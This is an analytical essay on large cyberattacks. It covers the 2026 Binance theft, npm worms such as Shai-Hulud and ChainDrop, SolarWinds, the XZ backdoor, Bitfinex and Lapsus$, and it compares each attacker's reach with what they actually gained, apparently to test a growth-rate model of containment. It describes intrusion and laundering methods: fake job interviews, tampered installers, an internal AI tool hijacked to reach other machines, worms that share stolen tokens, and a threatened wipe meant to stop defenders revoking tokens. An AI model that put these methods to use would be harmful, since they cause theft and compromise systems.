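Binance published its own account of the October 2026 theft five days afterwards. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the account begins in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team used a search engine to look for a developer tool and downloaded a copy that the attackers had tampered with. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the engineer wanted an AI coding product, and that the tampered file was an installer for Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software.

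Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords. But the attackers had learned what the engineer did and whom he worked with, and they next approached another Binance engineer. The growth-rate model leaves out this knowledge because it measures only machines or money. By that measure Binance had won, since the attackers' known holdings inside the company were back to zero.

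This second engineer was looking for a new job. In September, a man who claimed to be a project director at a company that did not exist contacted him on a genuine recruitment site. After interviews that included a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, the engineer received a coding test and downloaded it to his work computer. The test contained malicious code, which ran as he set it up, and Binance's security software missed it.

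On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an AI tool that Binance had built for its staff to get into two wallet engineers' devices. On one device they found a credential that let its holder start programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used it to start a program that could reach the signing service, the internal system that signs transfers from the hot wallets.

The attackers did not need to steal a key. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported that the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that Binance had divided the signing process among several machines, so there may have been no complete key to steal. This design makes a key much harder to copy, but it does not protect against someone who can obtain a signature by requesting it from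 the service.

Nearly all of this account comes from Binance, and it is preliminary. The company at first suspected a single engineer's laptop, then found other points of entry within days. Greig reported that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. The company also withheld some technical details so that other criminals could not use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026). Because it lost billions, Binance has some reason to portray its attackers as exceptionally skilled. It has said that outside experts will review the findings.

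### How much did the AI tool matter?

One view is that the victim's AI tool, which the attackers hijacked, was the only new thing in the attack, because every other step could have happened without AI.

The Bybit theft supports most of this. It too began on a developer's computer and ended with real signatures on transfers that nobody at the exchange wanted. Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are also old methods. The attackers used an Ethereum feature that has existed only since May 2025, which could count as a second novelty, although thieves had already used it against individual wallets.

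The attackers used the AI tool to get from one engineer's computer to two far more important ones. Like SolarWinds' Orion, the tool was trusted internal software with connections that an intruder could use. Binance has not explained exactly how the attackers used it, so it is unclear whether it saved them an hour or made the whole theft possible. Speed was probably not critical at that stage, because they took the money nine days after reaching the wallet engineers. But if they could not have reached those engineers without the tool, Binance had created the decisive weakness itself.

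### Four minutes, twenty minutes, four hours

The transfers began at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. By 20:09 five hot wallets had sent out 233 million XRP, and the attackers then transferred bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies. The cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs calculated that about $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

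After receiving alerts about the unusual transfers, Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not fully stop the thieves, who were not using the withdrawal system. They had also used the signing service to sign standing permissions that let their own programs keep moving coins out of a wallet without a new signature each time. Radar Digital reported that Binance had to work out a special procedure to cancel the permissions. The last unauthorised transfer, of about 2,960 ether, went through at 23:56, and Binance finished cancelling the permission on one of the wallets 14 minutes later.

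So brief control of the signing step led to almost four hours of control. The thieves took most of the money in the first 20 minutes and much less in the hours that followed.

### What freezing took back

Much of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for a dollar each. The issuer can freeze its tokens at any address. Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The attacker therefore lost the use of 28% of the haul within about 40 minutes.

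Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimated that the attacker still held roughly $2.4 billion after the freezes. Novaknown reported that this sum consisted of more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin.

The contrast with Bybit comes mostly from this difference between coins. Bybit's thieves took ether and tokens closely tied to it, so issuers could freeze little of what was stolen, however fast they acted. The Binance thieves also knew that issuers could freeze tokens. The FBI saw them converting stolen assets mainly into ether, and Circle's freeze worked because it came before they had converted any of its tokens.

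Defenders did nearly all of their freezing at the start. In the early hours of 30 October, Binance said about $3 billion had been frozen. It lowered this figure to $2.85 billion on 3 November, and the tracing company Elliptic still counted $2.85 billion as frozen or seized on 20 November. Three weeks of work by police, exchanges and tracing companies had apparently added nothing to the total, although it may have kept some of the money from being lost again.

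On these figures the thieves kept

(6.34 − 2.85) / 6.34 ≈ 55%

of what they took, or about $3.49 billion.

Very little of the frozen money has gone back to Binance. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, reported on 2 December, as the first major recovery. That is about 0.4% of the theft. About $32 million more is in a protected wallet on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, and Arbitrum's members have to vote before anyone can move it. The difference between frozen and returned money is worth billions to Binance but hardly matters to the thieves, who cannot spend it in either case. The thieves' retained gain therefore depends on how much defenders freeze, and the small recoveries are a poor measure of it.

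### Why the remaining 55% is not ready money

The 55% is an upper limit. Besides the $2.35 billion still in linked wallets, Elliptic had by 20 November traced another $149 million into mixing, a process that makes coins harder to follow. Together that is about $2.5 billion, or 39% of the haul. The rest of the 55%, roughly $1 billion, is neither frozen nor in those wallets. Investigators may have lost track of some of it, and the thieves probably lost some by selling less popular coins in a hurry at bad prices.

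Falling prices explain another part. The ether and bitcoin that the attacker held just after the theft were worth about $2.4 billion at the time. At the prices implied by Elliptic's November figures, roughly $1,760 for an ether and $64,500 for a bitcoin, the same coins were worth about $1.9 billion, a loss of about a fifth in three weeks. The attacker could have sold sooner, but only by selling a large amount of stolen cryptocurrency while every large exchange was watching for it.

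Laundering also takes time. By 7 November the Binance thieves had converted about $175 million into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). The Bybit thieves had converted about $1 billion in a similar number of days. The pace picked up between 17 and 20 November, when somebody emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets linked to the Binance theft, moving about $860 million, according to Radar Digital. Most of it only went to new addresses, and about $70 million became bitcoin.

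About 90% of the $149 million in mixed coins went through in those four days, or roughly $34 million a day. At that rate, mixing the $2.35 billion would take about ten weeks. The rate might not hold, because mixing hides a coin among other people's coins and works badly when most of the coins in the pool are stolen. Somebody must then buy the mixed coins with ordinary money, and Elliptic had seen few signs of such sales by 20 November.

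The launderers had enough people because software did most of the work. In the first days they moved funds to a new wallet about every 25 seconds, and by 20 November Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot" and thought that people were supervising ordinary automation rather than leaving it to an AI agent. On 18 November Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi for up to $6.5 billion, covering about 26,000 addresses. The order makes it riskier for companies to accept bitcoin from those addresses, though it can't stop the bitcoin from moving.

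North Korea may already have been paid. Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor's Chinese launderers take on the whole risk of a freeze when they receive the stolen coins. If so, anyone tracing the coins is following the launderers' money, and TraderTraitor's own gain was fixed when it sold them. Freezing coins would still hurt the group, because launderers who expect to lose some of them, or to wait months before selling them, will pay less for the next batch. For the same reason, the group's usable gain from this batch could be well below $2.5 billion.

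### The victim's balance set the size of the gain

| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value taken | About $1.5 billion | About $6.34 billion |
| First known break-in | A developer's laptop at Safe, 17 days earlier | An engineer's computer at Binance, about five months earlier |
| What the thieves emptied | One offline wallet | Hot wallets on ten blockchains |
| How they got valid signatures | Staff approved a disguised instruction | Their own program reached the signing service |
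| Share frozen | About 4% | About 45% |
| Left after freezing | About $1.4 billion | At most $3.49 billion |

The Binance thieves stole about four times as much as the Bybit thieves, but kept at most two and a half times as much after funds were frozen.

The size of each theft depended on what the victim's wallet held, not on how rich the thieves were. Once they could obtain a valid signature, they could take everything in the wallet, and a group with a tenth of TraderTraitor's money would have taken the same amount. Under compounding, by contrast, gains grow with the resources a group already has. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for taking nearly $300 million from another cryptocurrency company, KelpDAO, in April 2026, between the Bybit and Binance thefts. The group's gains therefore went from about $1.5 billion to $0.3 billion and then to $6.3 billion. Compounding cannot easily produce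 that sequence, unless the group had lost or spent most of its money before the KelpDAO theft and then grown enormously rich in the six months after it. Differences in what the victims held explain the sequence without those assumptions.

Money probably helped in other ways. A group that can pay skilled people for five months, and can afford to fail, can make more attempts and attack better-defended victims. Wealth may therefore affect how often a group succeeds and whom it attacks, even if it doesn't affect how much the victim's wallet holds. Two thefts by the same group are not enough evidence to separate these effects.

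The attackers could also reach only part of what each exchange held. Bybit held around $20 billion for its customers when it was robbed, and it lost one wallet. At Binance, the attackers could take only what the signing service could reach, and Binance decided how much to keep in those hot wallets. If the wallets had held a tenth as much on the evening of 29 October, the same five months of work would have yielded about $634 million.

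## Does wide reach usually become a large gain?

SolarWinds, Bybit and Binance are famous because their attackers gained so much, so they are a poor guide to how often wide reach yields little. The many compromises of open-source packages in 2025 and 2026 are a better sample, and most of them brought the attackers little gain that anyone can find. The attack with the widest reach, on software with more than 2 billion downloads a week, earned its author about $20. In the one large theft among them, somebody stole about $8.5 million with a key that an attack had exposed weeks earlier.

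### How one account reaches millions of computers

Programmers build most modern software out of packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish, usually for free. A package registry is an online library that stores and distributes packages. The largest, npm, hosts packages for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, and PyPI hosts packages for Python.

Packages depend on other packages, so a developer who installs one tool may also install hundreds of others, including small utilities such as chalk, which colours text, and debug, which prints messages for finding faults. Often one person maintains such a utility as a hobby. When that person publishes a new version, it becomes available to every project that accepts the newest release. An npm package can also run a script during installation, so a malicious version can act before anyone uses the package.

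To publish a package, a maintainer either logs in by hand or gives a build server a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the token can publish in the maintainer's name. Microsoft noted that an attacker with a single stolen token can publish malicious releases of every package the token's owner controls.

The reach of a break-in depends on whose account the attacker takes over. In June 2026 an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code, and poisoned at least 32 packages. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, put their combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. Two months later, another attacker used one GitHub account to poison 11 packages with about 515 million weekly downloads. The two break-ins were similar, but the packages in the second had about 6,400 times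 as many weekly downloads.

### Four attacks compared

On 8 September 2025 the developer Josh Junon, known online as Qix, fell for a phishing email about resetting his npm account's two-factor authentication. He confirmed the compromise in a comment quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*. The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. According to Protos' *Explained*, the Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security researchers, called it probably the largest supply-chain attack in history. The malicious code ran in the browsers of people visiting affected websites. When a visitor sent cryptocurrency, the code replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one that belonged to the attacker.

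The Shai-Hulud attacks began the same month and used a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself. The worm searches a developer's computer for passwords and tokens and uploads what it finds to GitHub. If it finds an npm token, it publishes infected versions of the victim's packages. The second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, became public on 24 November 2025 and infected up to 100 packages per victim, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*.

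ChainDrop, a descendant of that worm, started on 4 August 2026 from the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains a storage library called keyv. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) counted 11 packages that the attacker poisoned through this account and 433 more that the worm then infected by itself, all in under four hours.

In the last case, attackers stole credentials, but researchers saw no poisoned packages. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, dates the attack to 8 October 2026. Two GitHub accounts added a file called "security-audit" to hundreds of repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. The file was a workflow, a set of instructions that GitHub runs automatically, and it searched each project for passwords and keys. The security company Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories.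 Poireault does not explain the difference between the two counts, though copies made by other users could account for it. The method resembles that of an earlier campaign called GhostAction.

| | chalk and debug | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | ChainDrop | GhostAction variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| What the attacker compromised | One npm account, 18 packages | Many npm accounts, up to 100 packages each | One GitHub account and 11 packages, then 433 more | Two GitHub accounts |
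| Potential reach | Over 2 billion downloads a week | No comparable total | About 515 million downloads a week for the first 11 | Tens of thousands of repositories |
| Time before removal | 2 to 2.5 hours | A month for one infected extension | Under 2 hours for keyv, over 7 for some others | At least a day |
| Confirmed victims | Malicious code in at least 10% of cloud environments, almost no thefts | Over 12,000 computers | More than a dozen organisations | No total |
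| Known proceeds | About $20 | About $8.5 million, from one victim | None | None |

Sources classify ChainDrop differently. OPSWAT (2026), a security company, treats it as the latest wave of a campaign that also includes the original Shai-Hulud, version 2.0 and the "Mini Shai-Hulud" of May 2026. Microsoft calls it a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, and Likhith calls it an evolved form of version 2.0. These descriptions concern shared code and do not show that one group was behind all the attacks. Shai-Hulud's full source code has been public since 12 May 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код*), so anyone could have adapted it.

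The counts also vary by researcher. For ChainDrop, Microsoft reports more than 400 packages, while the security company Aikido found at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. But Aikido counted fewer infected versions than Likhith did, about 1,380 against 2,212. The twofold difference in packages matters little here because the gap between reach and proceeds is much larger.

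### Where the reach went

Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the packages targeted in the chalk and debug attack, and that the malicious code turned up in at least 10% of them.

Most of the others escaped because they installed nothing new that morning. A project usually keeps a list of the exact package versions it uses and keeps using them until someone updates the list. The developer 0xngmi told cryptocurrency users that the attack could affect only websites that had pushed an update since the hack, and that most of those would still be using the old, safe code.

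Still, one environment in ten within about two hours is a lot, and the attacker kept less than a tenth of what that reach was worth. *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025) quotes the Security Alliance's count of about five cents in ether and another $20. Protos found just over $900 in the attacker's main wallet, but much of it had arrived afterwards, including novelty coins that people sent to get attention.

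The attacker lost most of the potential gain after installation by choosing a poor payload. The code did nothing useful on a server. It could earn money only if a company rebuilt and published a web page containing it during those two hours, and a visitor then sent cryptocurrency from that page without noticing the wrong address. The code also had no way to stay on a machine, so each website was safe again once its owner replaced the page. The Security Alliance, whose head called the attack a "generational fumble", thought the industry "got lucky" because a quiet backdoor aimed at developers might have survived long enough to get into cryptocurrency apps.

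Wiz and the Security Alliance both considered the main harm to be the hours engineers spent checking their systems. Those hours were a loss to defenders that gave the attacker no usable resources.

Attackers who steal credentials do not need a visitor with a wallet, but most of what they steal is worthless. Shai-Hulud 2.0 exposed about 400,000 raw secrets, according to a Wiz figure repeated in Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0's impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope*. The worm ran its search tool without the setting that tests whether a password works, so most of the 400,000 were just strings in the right format. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that Wiz found hundreds of valid credentials among them, which works out to about one in a thousand.

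Defenders then cancelled most of the stolen credentials that still worked. By 28 December 2025, a month after the attack, more than 95% of the stolen GitHub tokens and more than 90% of the npm tokens no longer worked, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. GitHub, which owns npm, can cancel tokens in bulk without first working out which ones a thief holds. It invalidated 61,274 tokens during the May 2026 wave, according to VPN Central's *Mini Shai-Hulud attack hits @antv npm packages*, which cites Microsoft. Keys to cloud and AI services lasted longer. Each customer usually has to replace its own, and a careless replacement can break a working product.

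ChainDrop's code included a deterrent against cancelling stolen tokens. Marinho (2026) warned in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that cancelling one would set off a destructive program on the infected computer. Microsoft also described such a program and said that the worm tried to install it under some conditions. Unit 42 found the installer in its copy of the worm but no instruction that would run it. Even if the program never ran, the warning could help a thief if it made defenders wait to cancel the token.

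Attackers also make ordinary mistakes. According to ramimac (2025), in *Shai-Hulud*, the first Shai-Hulud worm sent the secrets it stole to a free web service that shut the address down after 100 requests. The secrets remained visible in GitHub's logs, so other people could still have collected them.

Known proceeds are a minimum, because thieves who sell passwords privately, or use them to read a company's files, don't disclose what they gain. Malware also stays on computers that installed a package before it was removed from the registry. On the afternoon of ChainDrop's release, its operator used a single Ethereum transaction to switch the worm to a new command server. Within about 19 hours, Unit 42 saw traffic between that server and victims on four continents. The lack of known proceeds from ChainDrop therefore doesn't mean the attacker gained nothing.

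Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. These companies have a commercial reason to publish large numbers for reach, but at least as much reason to publicise a large theft. The scarcity of reported thefts is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that few occurred, at least for thefts of money, which victims tend to notice.

### A stolen key worth $8.5 million

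Trust Wallet makes a browser extension that stores cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0 exposed some of the company's developers' GitHub secrets. Trust Wallet says these gave an attacker the extension's source code and a key to the Chrome Web Store, where users get their updates. A release normally needed internal approval and manual review, but the key let its holder upload one directly.

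On 8 December the attacker registered an internet domain resembling one of the company's own. A tampered version of the extension went out later that month and copied users' recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock everything in a wallet. SC Media's *Nearly $8.5M pilfered from Trust Wallet in Shai Hulud malware attack* gives the loss as almost $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets, or about $3,400 per wallet on average.

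Most of the reach produced no gain here too. The store listed about a million users, which CryptoSlate treated as a worst-case ceiling, and the thief emptied roughly one wallet for every 400 of them. But the payload suited its target, because every user of the extension had a wallet and one recovery phrase was enough to empty it. According to an early count in The Hacker News (2025), the thief still held about $2.8 million and had already moved more than $4 million on, mostly through exchanges.

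The theft also shows how little an attacker has to keep from one compromise to make the next one possible. By December, defenders had cancelled most of the stolen tokens, and the worm was spreading much more slowly. A growth-rate model fitted to the number of infected machines would have shown a steep decline, yet one working key was enough to produce the campaign's largest known gain.

The thief may not have been the worm's author. Shai-Hulud 2.0 put its stolen secrets in public repositories, so anyone could have found the key. Trust Wallet says only that the worm was "likely" responsible. If someone else used the key, the worm's author retained no gain from Trust Wallet, and the compromise multiplied the thief's resources instead.

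Although $8.5 million is a large loss for one victim, it is a small return for an attack this wide. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* tied the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, so the known proceeds average about $7,100 per organisation. On the public record, however, all of that money came from Trust Wallet. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* counted thousands of critical secrets across hundreds of companies and called each one a "potential onward attack waiting to happen". Most of those attacks have apparently not happened, or nobody has connected them with the worm.

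Other chains have run from one compromise to the next:

- Attackers stole tokens from users of Nx, a tool for building software, in August 2025. Wiz tied the first Shai-Hulud attack to that theft.
- In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a program that looks for security flaws, and stole developers' tokens. These opened the way to at least 47 npm packages, according to The Daily Perspective's *Blockchain-Backed Worm Spreads Across npm as Supply Chain Attacks Escalate* (2026).
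- On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of the TanStack web-programming packages in six minutes. The timeline in Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* connects the same campaign to a contributor's hijacked token and a contaminated release of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor. Poireault's magazine reported that month that a malicious version of Nx Console had led to a breach of GitHub's own internal repositories.
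- In October 2026 hackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to many AI models. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the packages went out through PyPI and Docker.

If the timeline's connection is right, the May chain is the most worrying, because it ended inside the company that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Even in that case, there is no public estimate of the value of what the attackers took. The chains are good evidence that stolen credentials can give attackers access to further systems, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators write up the links they find and have no link to report when a stolen token gives no further access.

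### A jump, then compounding

Self-spreading attacks combine an initial jump with compounding growth, and a growth-rate model needs to separate the two. In ChainDrop, the jump came when the attacker took over one account, and its size depended on what that account controlled. Growth then compounded because each infected computer that held a publishing token could infect more packages, which could infect more computers.

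The malicious version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC, and three minutes later the worm published its first infected package from someone else's account. By 10:39, when npm began removing packages, the worm had reached several large companies.

The compounding part follows a simple rule. Let R be the number of new infected packages that each infected package produces before the registry removes it:

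R = installations × share of those computers with a usable token × packages per token

Suppose that each infected package gets 100 installations, one computer in 1,000 holds a usable token, and each token gives access to 20 packages. Then R = 100 × 0.001 × 20 = 2, and the infection doubles with every round. If the registry removes packages twice as fast, each gets 50 installations, R falls to 1, and the infection stops growing. These numbers are invented, but the growth-rate model describes this competition between growth and removal well.

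ChainDrop's designers tried to raise the share of computers with a usable token. The worm could publish a stolen token in a public GitHub message, preceded by a fixed marker that other copies searched for. A copy on a computer with no token could then use one stolen from an earlier victim. Shai-Hulud 2.0 had a similar feature, according to Breached.Company (2025).

The compounding itself was uneven because the number of packages per token varied widely. Likhith found 141 infected packages under the name of ServiceTitan, a business software company, and only one under each of several other names. Four names accounted for 335 of the 433 packages, or 77%. An average of 20 or 30 packages per token would have predicted the total reasonably well, but it would have been wrong for almost every individual step.

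The worm multiplied the number of infected packages by about 40 but added very little to the downloads. The first 11 packages had about 515 million downloads a week, or roughly 2.2 billion a month. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave about 2 billion a month for the whole campaign. The worm's later spread did give the attacker access to the systems that companies such as ServiceTitan and Deliveroo use to build their software, which a thief might well value more than another hundred million downloads by strangers.

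### What a download count measures

Weekly download counts can overstate the number of victims. As Antipov noted, one project often uses several of the affected packages, so adding their downloads together counts the same computer more than once. Build servers may also download a package again each time they run, which can be hundreds of times a day.

A package's weekly download count covers every version, but the attacker controls only one version, for perhaps two hours. For keyv, 154 million downloads a week is about 915,000 an hour, or 1.5 million during the 100 minutes before npm restored the old version. Even that is far too high as an estimate of infections, because many of those downloads could not have delivered the malicious code. The malicious release was version 6.0.0, and by npm's usual rule a project that asks for version 5 accepts later releases of version 5 but not version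 6.

Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 environments. The true number was certainly higher, because Unit 42 could see only part of the internet, mainly its own customers, and Likhith's list of infected publishers alone has more than 10 names. But no evidence published so far suggests the number was anywhere near a million.

Download counts are a poor measure of an attacker's gain, though they set a rough ceiling on an attack and help defenders decide whom to warn first. The chalk and debug packages had over 2 billion downloads a week and yielded about $20, while an extension with a million users yielded $8.5 million. What the attacker could do on each machine mattered far more than the number of machines. Investigators who need an early estimate of the damage would do better to ask which keys the infected computers held, what those keys gave access to, and how soon their owners replaced them.

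## How much did the attackers have to begin with?

How much a theft multiplies an attacker's resources depends on what the attacker already had. Stealing $8.5 million would make a lone hacker rich but would add little to a government's resources.

A loose count of an attacker's starting resources includes only what the attacker spent on the successful operation. A strict count adds everything else the attacker could draw on beforehand, including a sponsor's money and staff, and the cost of earlier failures. A theft passes if its gain ratio is above 1, meaning that the attacker gained more than they started with. Most of the large thefts pass easily by the loose count, but only the 2016 theft from the Bitfinex exchange clearly passes by the strict one. The Bitfinex thief eventually lost the money.

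### Long accumulation

Many of the most famous jumps may seem sudden only because the years of accumulation before them were hidden. A state pays skilled people for a long time, and most of their attempts fail, with few of the failures becoming public, before one succeeds. If this is right, the growth-rate model is less wrong than it looks, because the attacker's skills and staff had been growing steadily and the compromise converted them into money or access.

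SolarWinds fits this account best. In February 2021 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate committee that the attacks had probably taken "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers" (Defense One, *Tech exec to Congress*, 2021). Smith thought only Russian intelligence could organise such an effort (Devanesan, *SolarWinds hack result of a “multi-decade” effort by cyber attackers*, 2021).

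Microsoft's staff reached this number by looking at all the engineering steps they had seen in the attacks and guessing how many engineers had worked on them. Errata Security (2021), a security company's blog, put the true number below 100. It argued that Microsoft had instead estimated how many engineers repeating the attacks would take, and that copying a piece of work takes about ten times the effort of doing it the first time. The attackers could use whatever happened to work and build on each lucky result, while someone repeating the attacks would have to get into the same places in the same way.

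The factor of ten is only a rule of thumb, and Smith was describing an estimate of how many people had done the work, not how many it would take to repeat it. But engineers at a very large company may well judge the size of a job by how many people their own company would assign to it. Microsoft, one of the victims, had 500 engineers investigating the attacks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft*. If Errata Security is right, those engineers outnumbered the attackers by more than five to one.

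Smith's figure also covers more than the Orion backdoor. Schneier, in *More SolarWinds News*, relayed an estimate that 30% of the campaign's victims did not use SolarWinds. And counting engineers doesn't measure how much work they did, because someone who spent a week on one tool counts as much as someone who worked on the attacks for two years.

To compare cases roughly, suppose a skilled attacker costs $50,000 a year, a guess that could be several times too high or too low. A thousand engineers working for two years would then cost $100 million, and a hundred would cost $10 million. Either way, the SVR had trained people and an espionage budget before it looked at SolarWinds.

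### Was Jia Tan one person?

The XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years of work, which makes a salaried team plausible. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the programmer Alejandro Colomar (2024) examined the time stamps on Jia Tan's changes to the code. Of 690 changes, 676 carried the time zone used in China and some neighbouring countries, and the other 14 carried zones that fit Israel or parts of eastern Europe. On 27 June 2023, Jia Tan's account recorded activity in both regions' time zones within 89 minutes. Nobody can travel that far so quickly, so Colomar suggested that at least two people had access to the account.

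Alternatively, one person may have set a computer's clock to Chinese time as a disguise and sometimes forgotten to. Colomar (2024) accepted that time zones can be false, and quoted a message from Jacob Bachmeyer, another member of the mailing list, who ignored the zones for that reason and studied only the underlying times. About 85% of the changes fell in the five hours after noon UTC. They stopped rather abruptly at 17:00, which Bachmeyer read as the end of an office workday, though he called the pattern a weak indicator. In China those hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., so they would also suit one person with a day job.

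The workload also doesn't show whether the attacker was one person or a team. The 690 changes come to about 24 a month, and most were small. One person could also have written the emails from other accounts that pressured the project's maintainer. At $50,000 a year, one person working half-time for 29 months would cost about $60,000, and five people working full-time for the same period about $600,000. The gain ratio is zero in both cases.

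### North Korea's thieves had practised

North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a record for the country and 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) takes these estimates from the tracing company Chainalysis. TraderTraitor, the group the FBI blames for the Bybit and Binance thefts, therefore belongs to a state that already had a large income from theft.

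Nobody outside North Korea seems to know how many people work for TraderTraitor, so the cost of the Binance theft is a guess. At $50,000 a year per person, $1 million would pay about 50 people for the five months of preparation, and $10 million would pay nearly 500.

The thieves had also practiced. Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that Chainalysis linked the Binance theft to dozens of earlier fake-interview thefts that brought in $14.3 million over 18 months. If that figure is right, the money could have paid about 190 people for those 18 months, and the group may have learned its method at no net cost.

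This partly supports the case for long accumulation, because the group's skill probably grew step by step. But its income from the method rose abruptly. The thieves kept up to $3.49 billion of the Binance money after freezes, about 240 times what all the earlier fake interviews had earned together.

### Bitfinex: one hacker and 119,754 bitcoin

Two other cases show that attackers can make such a jump without state backing. In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein broke into Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. He authorised more than 2,000 transfers, sending 119,754 bitcoin to a wallet he controlled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*. The Block put the value of the coins at the time at $72 million.

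Lichtenstein admitted to the hack and received a five-year prison sentence for conspiring to launder the proceeds. His wife, Heather Morgan, pleaded guilty to helping to launder them, but court documents indicate that she did not know about the theft until 2020. CoinDesk's *Bitfinex Hacker Ilya Lichtenstein Should Serve 5 Years in Prison, DOJ Says* (2024) reports that prosecutors said Lichtenstein had prepared for months and had stolen about $200,000 from another exchange earlier in the year of the hack.

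Six months of one person's work would cost $25,000 at the assumed rate. If Lichtenstein instead spent everything from the earlier theft, the attack cost him $200,000. The loose gain ratio at the time of the theft was therefore between about 360 and 2,900. The court documents cited here don't include his total wealth in 2016, but even if he had $1 million, the ratio of the gain to his holdings would have been 72.

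Lichtenstein held most of the coins for five and a half years and laundered 25,111 of them, or 21%. In February 2022 the US government seized about 95,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, from wallets that he and Morgan controlled. By August 2023 it had seized about $475 million more in assets tied to the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Husband and Wife Plead Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy*. Lichtenstein agreed to forfeit all the proceeds, and FinanceFeeds' *US Transfers Bitfinex Hack Bitcoin as Court Orders Return to Exchange* reports that the seized bitcoin must go back to Bitfinex. He kept almost nothing from the theft beyond what he had already spent.

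The gain ratio therefore depends heavily on when one measures it. For a model of containment, the early figure matters more, because an attacker who holds $72 million for five years has plenty of time to use it. Lichtenstein, however, had to convert the coins slowly to avoid revealing himself.

Steady growth did make him richer after the theft. The 95,000 bitcoin that the government later seized were worth about $57 million in 2016, and their price rose about 63-fold before the seizure, which is equivalent to doubling every 11 months. A growth-rate model that started the day after the theft would have described his fortune quite well, but it could not have predicted the source of the first $57 million.

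### Lapsus$: teenagers with borrowed tools

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers who broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, mostly in 2021 and 2022. In its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board counted eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, and found no evidence that any state was behind the group.

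The Lapsus$ hackers mostly used other people's tools and methods. They talked help-desk staff into resetting passwords, or kept sending an employee login requests until the employee approved one. They also took over victims' phone numbers to intercept the codes companies sent by text. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no use of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Robert Joyce, a member of the board, called the techniques "surprisingly low-cost" in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (Joyce, 2023).

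One member of Lapsus$ had even less than the rest. Lanterman (2023) reports that a court found in 2023 that an 18-year-old from Oxford had belonged to the group and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail. Police had taken his main laptop. He broke into the game's maker, Rockstar, with a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone, according to *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an anonymous Rockstar Files page that cites BBC coverage of the trial. As in the first break-in at Binance, the attacker still had the same knowledge after the machine was taken away.

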